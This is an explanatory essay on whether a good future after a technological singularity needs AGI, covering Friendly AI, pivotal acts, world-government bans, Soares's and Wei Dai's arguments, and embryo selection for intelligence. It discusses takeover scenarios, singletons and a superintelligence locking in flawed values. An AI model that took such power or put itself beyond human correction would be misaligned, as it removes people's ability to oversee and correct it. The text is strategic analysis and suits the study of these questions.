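# Whether a good future after the singularity requires artificial general intelligence

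## What the question asks and where it was raised

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds much smarter than present humans begin to drive events. Most writers who take the prospect seriously expect those minds to be machines, and many expect their arrival to end badly unless someone prepares for it. They disagree about whether a good outcome requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), a designed machine that can learn and reason across roughly the whole range of tasks that humans can. Some would rather make humans smarter first. Others would copy human minds into computers, or stay with AI systems that each do one kind of job, and perhaps use those systems to stop anyone from building AGI. The argument took shape between 2011 and 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members often write about AI risk, but the main ideas are older.

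### The basic terms

Superintelligence means any mind, of any origin, that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel trace the idea to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design a still better machine, and so on. He called the result an intelligence explosion, and it remains the standard example of how a singularity might begin.

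A positive singularity is one after which humanity or its values survive and do well. One example is a world in which far smarter minds have cured ageing and people still run their own lives. A world without biological humans would also qualify if its inhabitants still cared about the things humans care about, though not everyone would call that a success.

Narrow AI is AI that is competent at only one task or a small family of tasks, however well it performs them. The usual example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not make a valid chess move. AGI has no agreed example, but a machine that could learn tax law one month and laboratory chemistry the next, as a capable person might, would qualify.

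The line between the two is not sharp. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. That ability comes in degrees along many dimensions, and they see no non-arbitrary way to combine these into a single score. A system might outperform every chemist and programmer but fail at simple tasks that a child can do. People who agree about everything such a system can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI.

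Intelligence amplification (IA) means raising human intelligence by genetic, medical or brain-machine methods, for instance by selecting embryos whose genes predict higher intelligence. Uploading, which technical writers call whole brain emulation, means scanning a particular brain and running a working copy, called an upload, on a computer. An uploaded mathematician, for example, could go on proving theorems on a server, possibly much faster than before. Neither an enhanced human nor an upload is an AGI, because nobody designed the mind. Either could in principle become a superintelligence, so an argument that a good future needs superintelligence does not show that it needs AGI.

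Friendly AI is the older name for aligned superintelligence, a superintelligent AI that reliably serves human values. If its users asked it to wipe out a disease, it would look for a cure and would not consider killing the carriers.

### How the question arose

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways superhuman intelligence could arise: computers could "wake up", large networks could do so together with their users, interfaces between people and computers could become so intimate that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain.

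Vinge observed that people who imagine such minds usually imagine an AI project, and he presented IA as a separate path. He thought it was very likely the easier one, because humans already have solutions to the hardest development problems. He reasoned that building up from a human should be easier than working out what a human mind is and then building a machine that does all of it. He used IA broadly, to include chess teams of humans and programs, software for group work, the whole Internet with its users, and electrodes in developing brains. Later writers on the subject mostly use the term only for changes to the person.

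Vinge could not say whether the easier path was also the safer one. Near the end of the essay, he admitted that he had hoped to find clearly safer approaches among the IA proposals but had not. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge himself worried that millions of years of evolution had made humans treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign than an amplified human.

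Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, gave the question a more systematic form in 2011, when he posted an outline of the singularity scenarios that are "not completely disastrous". He imagined futures in which humanity or its values had survived, then worked backwards to how each had come about. He meant the outline to list outcomes with a non-negligible chance of happening, and he kept the question of which to aim for separate.

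| What comes first | How it might go | Where AGI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading | Uploads make themselves superintelligent or build Friendly AI, then take over the world; or they take over first, acting as one "superorganism"; or many uploads compete | Optional; in some branches nobody builds it |
| IA | A government clones a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann; parents gradually improve their children's genes; people use drugs or brain-computer interfaces | Open; the branch ends by asking whether uploading or designed AI follows |
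| Designed AI | A project of any size, from an international body to a small organization, open or secret, either plans for Friendliness or escapes catastrophe for some other reason | From the start |
| IA and AI together | Human and machine intelligence grow side by side, with neither clearly ahead | As half of the process |

The uploading branch has the most possible outcomes. Uploads that take over as a superorganism can improve themselves at their own pace, build Friendly AI, or stop, which Wei Dai called stasis. Competing uploads can produce a singleton (a single decision-making power at the highest level in the world, able to block any rival), set off an AGI intelligence explosion after all, or keep competing.

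A reader objected to Wei Dai that IA and machine intelligence are complements. The reader predicted that the most important augmentation of humans would come from machines that process what reaches the senses, process the body's actions before they take effect, and do further work that bypasses the brain entirely. On this view, a person with an army of robots differs little in practice from the army alone. Wei Dai replied that the way to tell which came first is to look at the moment when purely machine minds overtake augmented humans in total intelligence, power and wealth. If humans have by then risen well above today's level, IA came first. Otherwise, uploading or designed AI came first, depending on what the machine minds are. Wei Dai added the last row because some cases would be too close to call.

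The outline has no row for narrow AI. That possibility came up in the discussion of Wei Dai's follow-up, *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), which took up the question he had set aside of which direction to push in. He assumed that humanity will sooner or later want at least one Friendly superintelligence, since he thought the present state of affairs was unlikely to last. He leaned towards IA or uploading first because he doubted that unenhanced humans could build such a superintelligence safely. Justin Shovelain had recently circulated a draft that also argued for "IA first", and most of the two dozen people who saw it agreed or nearly agreed.

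One reader of the follow-up then asked why anyone wanted a singularity at all. If the goals were to cure old age, end scarcity, settle space and avoid extinction, the reader suggested, a group of amplified humans might reach them without AGI. The reader thought unenhanced humans would probably reach them too, only more slowly, and that fairly modest advances in narrow AI and robotics, combined with a new economic system, could supply everyone's basic needs. A second commenter was less confident that progress in so many fields would continue. They did not settle the question, but their exchange showed how much the answer depends on the goals chosen. The first reader conceded that preventing all deaths, including accidental ones, might be beyond humans without enhancement. This reader still hoped to develop AGI, one small step at a time, after the basic problems had been solved without it.

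In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that hoped to see Friendly AI built, by its own staff if necessary, and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) listed twenty-five strategic questions that he wanted answered. They included whether to "push" on whole brain emulation, how hard Friendly AI is to create, and whether there is a safe way to do uploads "where they don't turn into neuromorphic AI", that is, AI that borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any particular person. The worry is that engineers could learn enough from uploading research to build neuromorphic AI before anyone can copy a whole person. A project meant to avoid designed AI would then make it arrive sooner.

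Another question on the list was how difficult it would be to stabilize the world "so we can work on Friendly AI slowly". Friendly AI is the assumed goal here, and stabilization would only provide more time to reach it. Someone could propose stabilizing the world with narrow AI, enhanced humans or a treaty, and still believe that the best future eventually needs a superintelligent machine.

By then critics had proposed many things the institute should do instead, though they agreed on little except that it was wrong. Wei Dai's *Cynical Explanations of FAI Critics (Including Myself)* (2012) lists uploading, IA, better laws and institutions, computer security, "Tool AI" (AI that does what its users ask within limits and does not pursue goals on its own), trusting mainstream AGI researchers, and not worrying about the singularity at all. Wei Dai was also suspicious of his own preference. He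 had noticed that he tended to start out optimistic about a technology and lose hope as he learned the details, which left him most hopeful about the technologies he knew least. The same bias could affect anyone comparing AGI, whose problems researchers have examined closely, with alternatives that have had less scrutiny.

### Ending the danger and reaching the best future

Much of the disagreement about whether AGI is necessary comes from treating two goals as one. Rob Bensinger of MIRI separated them when a reader asked him whether narrow AI might be enough. One goal is to end the period in which humans could at any moment destroy the world with AI. An action that ends this period and keeps anyone from later building an uncontrolled superintelligence is called a pivotal act. The other goal is to solve humanity's remaining problems and set it on course for something close to the best possible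 future.

Bensinger guessed that the AI behind a successful pivotal act would have to be AGI, but he was not highly confident of it. He was much more confident that AGI would be needed for the larger goal of an AI that carries out what humans would want if they knew more and thought faster, called coherent extrapolated volition. Such an AI has to reason about everything, including human minds, and its builders have to be able to trust it to do so. Bensinger argued that if they feel they must restrict it, they are not ready to give it this task.

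Bensinger thought it might be wise to restrict an AI used for a pivotal act. The operators could keep the system to low-level physics, so that it helps them build some protective technology and never reasons about the operators themselves. He would still call it AGI, because it has the kind of reasoning that can model physical processes in general, just as a person who has never studied physics is still a general intelligence. Someone else could call the same machine narrow because it works on a single subject. Bensinger's guess that a pivotal act needs AGI is thus partly a choice about what counts as AGI and partly a guess about what sort of thinking the task requires, and only the latter matters for safety.

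The same distinction separates MIRI's earlier and later plans. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai looked back on his old debates with the organization. In the comments, he distinguished its plan of around 2013, a Friendly AI that would govern the course of events, from its later idea of an AI that performs one limited task to remove the immediate danger. An objection to one plan may not apply to the other. For example, a small team's mistakes about ethics matter more if its AI will shape the whole future than if it will do one job and stop.

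### What "requires" can mean

The weakest claim an opponent of AGI can make is that a good future without it is possible. One coherent scenario is enough to establish this, and several branches of Wei Dai's outline would serve. But the claim implies nothing about what anyone should do.

A more ambitious claim is that things are more likely to go well if something other than AGI comes first. A person can accept this and still believe that AGI will eventually follow. Many supporters of uploading, or whole brain emulation, have held both views. Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that the vast majority of participants in an informal workshop poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit believed whole brain emulation would allow a safer route to AGI.

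Then there is the matter of time. An alternative that would be safer if it arrived first is of little use if AGI arrives before it. A simple sum shows how the pieces fit together. Let $q$ be the chance that the alternative comes before AGI, $a$ the chance of a good outcome if it does, and $g$ the chance of a good outcome if AGI comes first. The overall chance of a good outcome is

$$P = qa + (1-q)g.$$

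Suppose, using invented numbers, that the future goes well 20% of the time if AGI comes first and 60% of the time if the alternative does, but even a strong push gives the alternative only a 5% chance of arriving first. The push then raises the overall chance of a good future from 20% to 22%. If it also draws talent away from making AGI safe, so that $g$ falls to 17%, the overall chance drops to about 19% and the push does harm. If $g$ is 17% but $q$, the chance that the alternative arrives first, is 50%, the overall chance is over 38%. The value of a large safety advantage therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can hold AGI back.

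Work on Friendly AI can also take resources from intelligence amplification (IA). Wei Dai argued in 2011 that this does damage if an unfriendly AI is about as hard to build as IA and a Friendly one is much harder.

### What has changed since 2011

When Wei Dai wrote his outline, the AI in practical use consisted of narrow systems such as chess programs, search engines and the first voice assistants. Nobody knew how to build AGI, so doing without it required no decision. Wei Dai reasoned that if AGI were more than a century away, uploading or IA would probably produce a singularity first without any special push, so he proposed a planning horizon of at most 100 years. Another commenter preferred 150.

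The leading AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose. The same model writes software, drafts contracts and answers medical questions, and its developers try to widen that range with each version. People still disagree about whether any of these systems is AGI, which is to be expected because AGI is a matter of degree. Expected timelines have also shortened. In a 2025 statement that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Google DeepMind said that AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks could arrive within the coming years.

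Keeping AI narrow has therefore become a form of restraint that someone has to enforce. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human's long policy paper, recommends closing the "Gates" to uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while building many other kinds of AI and the institutions to govern them. In his 2025 retrospective, Wei Dai still favoured pausing or slowing AI development to buy time. One commenter agreed that delay was worth attempting but held that someone would eventually build a superintelligent AI anyway. He thought building one takes ideas more than computing power, and that people are already making progress on the ideas.

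## The argument that a good future needs superintelligence

The claim that a good future needs AGI contains two claims that are easy to run together. One is that the future needs some mind far smarter than today's humans. The other is that this mind has to be a designed machine. The argument for both has three premises:

1. A world with only present-day human intelligence will not last. It ends in collapse, in a hostile superintelligence or in a Friendly one.
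2. Most of the value that the future could hold is out of reach for humans who have no superintelligence to help them.
3. Of the possible ways to get a superintelligence, only designed AI will do.

It follows that a good future needs AGI, since a designed superintelligence is at least an AGI.

Wei Dai supplied the first premise in 2011. Nate Soares of MIRI supplied the second in 2022, when he argued that superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future but far from sufficient. Either premise alone is a reason to want superintelligence, but they concern different senses of "good". The first implies that a good future needs superintelligence to last, and the second implies that it needs superintelligence to come anywhere near the best possible future. Someone who believes that humans can keep civilization going indefinitely still has to answer the second premise.

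Neither premise depends on where the superintelligence comes from, so the argument needs its third premise to get from superintelligence to AGI. Wei Dai's wording allows for a Friendly superintelligence that people build "either from scratch, or by improving human minds". Soares compared a future with superintelligent AI to one in which humans never develop advanced AI or radical intelligence amplification, so his comparison cannot show that enhanced humans or uploads would fall short. He added that the result depends a lot on how much amplification or AI assistance the imagined world without superintelligence allows.

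In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) also used numbered premises for a related argument, because they make clear what an opponent has to deny. He argued that AI of at least human level will arrive, followed by AI smarter than any human, and then by AI as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. This is a forecast, and it leaves open whether the result would be good. Chalmers also uses "AI" more broadly than most people in the debate. One of his arguments for human-level AI is that people will eventually be able to emulate a brain, so a superintelligent upload counts as AI in his sense. Someone who uses the word his way can accept that a good future needs AI while thinking of uploads, but would reject the third premise if AGI is defined as a designed machine.

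### Whether a world without superintelligence can last

Wei Dai wrote only a few lines about the first premise. He thought it likely that, without a Friendly superintelligence, a hostile one would eventually arise or civilization would collapse. He doubted that a world with nothing smarter than present-day humans would remain stable over the billions of years the universe has left.

That length of time matters a great deal. Let $h$ be the chance that civilization collapses or builds a hostile superintelligence in any one century. If $h$ never changes, the chance of getting through $n$ centuries is

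$$(1-h)^n.$$

If $h$ is one in a thousand per century, civilization has about a 90% chance of lasting ten thousand years, but only about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting a million. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, it would have to keep $h$ below about one in 14 million.

The calculation assumes that the danger stays constant, but it could fall. If it starts at 10% per century and halves every century after that, the chance of surviving forever is about 81%. The first premise is therefore best read as a claim that only a Friendly superintelligence can reduce the danger and keep it low.

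Muehlhauser described a possible exception in 2013. He asked readers to suppose that the world is now unstable and will probably settle within a couple of centuries into one of four stable outcomes: Friendly AI, unfriendly AI, extinction from some other cause, or a global government powerful enough to prevent AGI from being developed. He offered this list as a starting point for thinking about strategy and did not try to prove it was complete. He noted, for example, that a nuclear war might kill all but 100,000 people and delay the outcome by centuries.

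Wei Dai's list omits the fourth outcome, but the two lists cover different spans of time. A government that prevented AGI for ten thousand years would be extraordinarily stable by historical standards, though ten thousand years is short compared with the billions of years Wei Dai had in mind.

Such a government might last, partly because it would have no foreign enemies, which brought down many past states. It could also control education and the choice of its own successors. And it might not need much force. Chalmers lists three kinds of "defeaters" that could stop intelligent beings from creating still more intelligent ones: disasters, disinclination and active prevention. If most people came to believe that building a superintelligence would be bad, many would be disinclined to try, and the government would need less policing to prevent it.

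However, the government has to stop every secret AGI project, year after year, because a single success would defeat the ban. This gets harder as computers become cheaper and scientists learn more about intelligence, unless the government restrains computing and science too. Muehlhauser suggested that it might have to prevent advanced nanotechnology, IA and uploading as well as AGI. The officials who enforce the ban would also be in the best position to break it, because they would know what the forbidden research looks like and could choose not to enforce the ban against themselves.

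Space travel makes the problem worse. A colony a thousand light years away could build a superintelligence, and a government on Earth would learn of it a thousand years later. A lasting ban would need either enforcers in every colony who stayed loyal for millennia or a prohibition on leaving. The prohibition would be more secure, but Soares thought the freedom to leave was one of the main things that could make a future without superintelligence go well. He expected humans of present-day intelligence to settle a great many stars if pilgrims could always set off and try a new way of living when the old institutions decayed. Without that freedom, he saw a big chance that humanity would fall into some bad state and never get out.

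Soares also gave odds of four to one that a humanity permanently without superintelligence would eventually lose control of its part of the universe to aliens or to an AI that aliens had built, a danger that a human government could not forbid. Humans seem to have appeared early in cosmic history, which he took as some evidence that aliens exist. If intelligent life almost never evolves, there is no particular reason for it to appear early. But if it evolves easily, expansionist species will eventually occupy most of space, and any new species has to appear before they do.

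Soares estimated that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light years away. He put the chance that aliens would overpower humans at 50%, that runaway alien AI would do so at 30%, and that humans would keep control at 20%. He called the figures rough and unstable. They depend on a theory about alien life based on one known case of intelligent life, and they add little to the argument for anyone not already convinced by that theory. But they show why someone might accept the first premise even if humans governed themselves perfectly.

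The Friendly outcome needs the same scrutiny as the government. People usually assume that a Friendly superintelligence would be stable because it could detect and stop threats that humans would miss. In a more recent discussion of plans to build one, a commenter asked how people who have permanently given away all their power could enforce any bargain they had made. A superintelligence could also preserve a small flaw in its values as effectively as it preserved everything else, which is a reason to doubt that the Friendly outcome is safer than a government. But a human government can also drift or come under the control of people who would misuse it, and it has much less intelligence to work with.

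Whether the government's world would count as a positive singularity depends on what the government forbids and how it enforces its laws. If it prevents AGI, uploading and large gains in human intelligence, the future might be good, but there will be no singularity, because minds much smarter than present humans will never drive events. If it forbids only AGI, enhanced humans or uploads could still bring about a singularity. If it relies on a superintelligent AI to enforce its laws, the singularity has already happened, and AGI was part of it.

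### A very good future and the best one

Soares began his case for the second premise by noting that humans can hold fewer than ten things in working memory, while a machine might attend to millions of complex thoughts and the relations between them. More intelligence sometimes means finding a solution sooner, and sometimes finding one that nobody would otherwise have found. He thought that working out what the future should look like was a difficult problem of this kind, and that the best future would contain new sorts of minds that realize human ideals better than human brains can. He guessed that giving up on superintelligence altogether would make the future orders of magnitude worse than it could be with fully aligned superintelligence.

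Soares did not think unaided humans would do badly by ordinary standards. If neither aliens nor their own mistakes destroyed them, he expected that they could eventually do a decent amount of what a superintelligence would have done, though it would take an enormous number of people cooperating well and going very slowly. He also expected that building AGI with anything like current methods would, by default, leave the reachable universe empty of value, which he considered far worse than a future without superintelligence. A person can therefore accept everything he wrote about the value of superintelligence and still want to prevent anyone from building it for a long time. Soares himself wanted delay, but he thought it implausible that humanity would never build it.

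The reader who asked Wei Dai's audience in 2011 why anyone wanted a singularity had more modest goals, and thought a group of enhanced humans with IQs of around 250 might be enough to achieve them. The second commenter replied that people should stop at 250 if every further gain in intelligence would make success less likely, but thought this so implausible that anyone who came to believe it should recheck their reasoning.

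The first reader wanted to know how much intelligence is enough for a list of goals, whereas the commenter was considering whether more would still help after that. Some finite amount may well be enough for the list, and more would probably still help, if only because people with more ability can choose more ambitious goals. The second premise follows from the commenter's point only if the gains beyond the list are large compared with everything on it.

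Researchers at Forethought, which studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI, have tried to say how large those gains could be. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* separates Surviving, the probability of avoiding a future of almost no value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if humanity does survive. Measured as a fraction of the best achievable future, the overall expected value is roughly the product of the two:

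$$V \approx S \times F.$$

If $S$ is 80% and $F$ is 10%, the expected value is 8% of what was possible. Making survival certain raises it to 10%, while doubling Flourishing instead raises it to 16%. The first premise is mainly about $S$, though over a much longer period than a century, and the second is about $F$.

The philosopher MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that $F$ could be low even in a world that most people would call a utopia. He compares such a world with Cockaigne, the medieval fantasy of a land where people stay young and have as much food and sex as they want. A medieval peasant might think that people in rich countries today already live there, yet these countries still have serious faults that the peasant would not have thought of. A future that satisfies everyone's present wishes could have faults that are just as hard for us to foresee.

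This supports the idea that a very good future may be far from the best one, but gives weaker support to the idea that superintelligence would close the gap. Forethought describes several ways in which a society could reach a near-best future. So many kinds of future might count as near-best that most societies would reach one without trying. Otherwise, people in general might converge on the right moral view and act on it, or a minority who hold that view might get most of what they want through compromise. Superintelligent advisers might help with convergence or compromise. But people who do not care what is right will not act on good moral advice, and a superintelligence that serves them could take them further from a near-best future, and faster.

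The nearer benefits are also in doubt. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) examines the claim that society should accept more climate change now to develop a superintelligence that will later solve it. The chapter concludes that nobody has sufficient reason to believe that a superintelligence able to solve major human problems is close. This is a strong objection to accepting known harms today in the hope that superintelligence will fix them, but it matters less for Soares's claim, which is about what the future could hold over millions or billions of years and would be just as true if superintelligence took five centuries to arrive.

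Bensinger thinks the best future needs general AI to carry out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which means working out what humans would want if they knew more. To do this, an AI would have to understand how people form their values, how those values would change with better information, and what it is physically possible to build. It could not do this if its designers kept it away from psychology or confined it to chemistry.

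Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, proposed CEV, and his version starts from all humans with equal weight. One reader of Soares's essay complained that CEV depends on whose wishes go into it. A defender replied that starting from his own brain alone would lead to the same final answer as starting from everyone's. He said he would want the process to take everyone else into account, and his selfish wishes would use up almost none of the matter and energy in space. If different people's wishes lead to different final answers, there may be no single best future, which the second premise needs as a standard for judging others.

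Even if Bensinger is right that an AI with this job has to be general, his reasoning does not show that the job has to go to an AI. Enhanced humans and uploads are general minds too, and they could try to work out what humanity would want on reflection. Unenhanced humans could try as well, though they would take longer and make more mistakes.

### A world that bans AGI for a million years

In one hypothetical future, specialised AI systems have helped doctors cure every disease known today, and nobody is poor. A world government prevents anyone from building AGI and forbids uploading and large increases in human intelligence. Ten billion people live on Earth, each for about a hundred years, and their civilization lasts a million years.

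Actual proposals don't specify anything like a million years. *Keep The Future Human* recommends that humanity decline to replace itself with machines "at least for a while", and *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* presents narrow AI as the much safer way to reach such a future. The imagined world is useful because it gives opponents of AGI almost everything they could ask for. It has a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, which came first when Chalmers listed the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion.

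If such a world is possible, the first premise is false in its strongest form, which holds that a world without superintelligence must before long collapse or give way to a hostile or Friendly superintelligence. Wei Dai's more careful version survives, because he wrote only that these endings were likely, and a million years is a thousandth of a billion. Imagining such a world also doesn't make it probable. It would have an even chance of lasting a million years only if its risk of ending averaged no more than about one in 14,000 per century. Aliens might have arrived in that time, but if Soares is right about the distances, they could arrive at any time within hundreds of millions of years, so a million years would most likely pass without an arrival.

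If the second premise means that no very good future is possible without superintelligence, the imagined world refutes it too. A hundred trillion people have lived in that world, free of poverty and every disease known today. Whether it also refutes what Soares meant by the premise depends on how value adds up.

Suppose value grows in proportion to the number of good lives. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If each could support as many people as the Sun does, a civilization that spends a million years in health and plenty on one planet achieves about one part in 100 billion of what was possible in its own galaxy. It also ranks low on Soares's scale of outcomes, where "Pretty Good" starts at a future as valuable as filling the reachable universe with computers that run lives about as good as that of a fairly happy person in 2022. On any view that adds up good lives, one planet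 falls far below that threshold, which puts this civilization in the category Soares called "Conscious Meh".

Now suppose that each additional life adds less than the one before, so that a future with $n$ good lives achieves a fraction

$$\frac{n}{n+k}$$

of the greatest possible value. If $k$ is one trillion, a number chosen only for illustration, the same hundred trillion lives achieve 99% of it. On this view almost nothing of value was out of reach, and the second premise is false.

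Much of the dispute about the second premise is therefore about ethics, and better forecasts of technology would not settle it. Even the first way of counting does not clearly favour superintelligence. The civilization lost most of the galaxy because it stayed at home, and Soares believed that humans of present-day intelligence could settle the stars if they were free to go. At a tenth of the speed of light, a ship could cross the Milky Way in about a million years. A defender of the premise has to argue that superintelligence would help people get much more value from each star's resources, through better decisions or through kinds of minds that humans could neither become nor create without it. Soares believed this, but he offered it as a default guess.

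The imagined world has no superintelligence of any origin, so it does not challenge the third premise, but a small change would. Suppose the government still bans AGI but allows uploading and enhancement, and after five hundred years a group of uploaded scientists make themselves superintelligent. They use their abilities well, helping their civilization survive and reach futures that its other members could not have imagined. This world has had a positive singularity without AGI. The first two premises can both be true in it, but the third is false.

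A reader of Muehlhauser's 2013 post thought something similar could happen without a ban if improving humans turned out to be easier than improving machines. Enhanced humans might then stay so far ahead that nobody would find it worthwhile to develop superhuman AGI. Another reader replied that an AI would not have to outpace its creators, because once it was clever enough to improve its own design, it could do so however clever they had become. The second reader also argued that large computers that already existed could probably run such an AI, while comparable improvements to the brain would need hardware that was decades away.

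## Raising human intelligence first

Some supporters of intelligence amplification (IA) hope that smarter humans would not need AGI. Others expect AGI to come eventually and want smarter humans to build it. Both plans require many more people as intelligent as the smartest people today, and perhaps some who are far smarter, before anyone builds an uncontrolled superintelligence. Methods of IA differ enormously in how far they could raise intelligence and how long they would take.

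### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilization (IVF), a clinic fertilizes several eggs outside the body and transfers one of the resulting embryos to the womb. Clinics already use genetic tests to avoid embryos with single-gene diseases. Selecting for intelligence works similarly but uses a polygenic score, which combines the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. To calculate it, a laboratory reads the genome from a few of the embryo's cells and adds up the variants associated with higher test scores in large studies, weighting each by the strength of the association. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest polygenic score.

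The expected gain depends on how accurate the score is and how many embryos there are. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains in the population. About half of the genetic variance lies between siblings, because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of $15\sqrt{R^2/2}$. The best of $n$ embryos should then beat the average embryo by

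$$\text{gain} = i(n) \times 15 \times \sqrt{R^2/2},$$

where $i(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten embryos $i(n)$ is 1.54, so the gain is about 3.7 points if the score explains 5% of the variance and 11.5 points if it explains 50%. A tenfold improvement in $R^2$ only about triples the gain. Extra embryos help even less, since $i(n)$ rises to just 2.51 for a hundred embryos and 3.24 for a thousand.

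Shulman and Bostrom (2014) gave the higher of these estimates in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that discusses their table, they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings, which corresponds to $R^2 = 0.5$ in the formula. No score available at the time came close to that. Even so, they expected selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years.

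In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used an existing score that explained 4.3% of the variance in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random, simulated ten children for each of 500 pairs, and found a median gain of 3.0 points, close to the 3.4 that the formula predicts. With five embryos, which is typical of an IVF cycle, the gain fell to about 2.5. They also estimated that a thousand embryos would yield only 1.7 times the gain from ten. Using the exact expected maxima instead of their approximation raises that ratio to 2.1, which is still small for a hundred times as many embryos.

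Any one family also can't count on the average gain. In one of Karavani and colleagues' examples, average parents choose among ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variance. They can expect a child with an IQ of about 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of falling below the population average. The team checked its predictions using height in 28 large families with grown children. *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, in Science News, reported that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of the families. In five families, that child was shorter than the family average.

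Polygenic scores have improved since then. Lin (2026), in *What do polygenic scores really predict?*, estimates that the best ones explain up to 18% of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes. But most studies compare unrelated people, so a score can partly reflect differences in wealth or schooling that correlate with certain genes. Those differences don't help a couple choose between their embryos, which would all grow up in the same home. Companies that sell embryo selection therefore need to test their scores on siblings, as *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains.

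Researchers at one such company recently did this with 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health database. Their score explained 16.4% of the variance in the population, a correlation of about 0.41, which fell only to about 0.36 within families. Because the intelligence test had just 13 questions and took a few minutes, they also estimated the correlation for a perfectly reliable test. Combined with a smaller sample of American children, this gave about 0.45 within families. Squaring the two within-family correlations gives 12.6% and 20%, the shares of variance to use in the formula.

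| Accuracy assumed | Share of variance | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score available in 2019 | 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| New company score, raw test results | 12.6% | 4.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| A sceptic's upper limit | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| New company score, corrected for test error | 20% | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Assumption of 2014 | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Outsiders cannot verify the company's newest accuracy figures because it has kept the details of its score secret. One of the paper's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting it unless the authors disclosed those details. The sceptic's limit comes from the essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, which takes 14% as the most that any score of this kind could explain within families. The company's corrected figure is higher, which is possible if the studies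 behind the limit also used unreliable tests. For comparison, the essay notes that one person's IQ results typically differ by 8 points between two tests taken a month apart.

The same essay describes a stranger finding from UK Biobank. Genetic variants that appear to raise a child's IQ when the child carries them tend to go with a lower IQ in the child when only the parents carry them. Nobody has a good explanation. Part of the gain might reverse in the next generation, but according to the essay, an unidentified source of error in the studies is more likely.

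Clinics also lose embryos during IVF. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* models the whole process, including losses from abnormal embryos, freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage. With the best score of 2016, choosing one embryo in ten should have gained about 3 points, but the expected gains for two real groups of patients were 0.4 and 0.7. A score twice as accurate would roughly double these gains, which would still be below 2 points.

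Clinics nevertheless already use polygenic scores to help parents choose embryos deemed healthy or intelligent, according to Ishii's *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (2026). The 2025 review *Foretelling the Future* described the practice as experimental, with most of the data coming from models rather than clinical outcomes. The first baby chosen with a polygenic score was born in 2020, so nobody will be able to compare the predictions with adult IQs for many years. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, the bioethicist Jonathan Anomaly explains that most parents consider disease risks as well as predicted IQ. This further reduces the gain in intelligence.

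Even a modest rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. On a normal curve, about one person in 31,600 has an IQ above 160. If the mean rose by 10 points and the spread stayed the same, the proportion would be one in 2,300, or about 13 times as many. Embryo selection would have a smaller effect because choosing every embryo from the upper end of its family's range also narrows the spread. If all couples chose among ten embryos using a genetic score accurate enough to raise the mean by 10 points, there would be about six times as many people above 160 as today. If one couple in a hundred did so, the number would rise by only about 5%.

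### Repeated selection, cloning and editing

Iterated embryo selection would select embryos over several generations in the laboratory. Technicians would read the genomes of a set of embryos and keep the best. They would take stem cells from them, turn the cells into sperm and eggs within about six months, and combine these to make new embryos. They would then start again, and only the last generation would grow into children. Sparrow (2013), a philosopher, called this "in vitro eugenics". EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry, credits Shulman with the modern version of the idea, from 2009.

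Each round of embryo selection starts from better parents and reshuffles their genes, so gains can accumulate instead of levelling off as they do when a couple makes more embryos. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ten rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could raise IQ by up to about 130 points. Nobody knows what an IQ of 230 would mean, because IQ measures rank among existing people and none of them are near that level. The total gain also depends on thousands of small genetic effects still adding up in combinations that no person has ever had.

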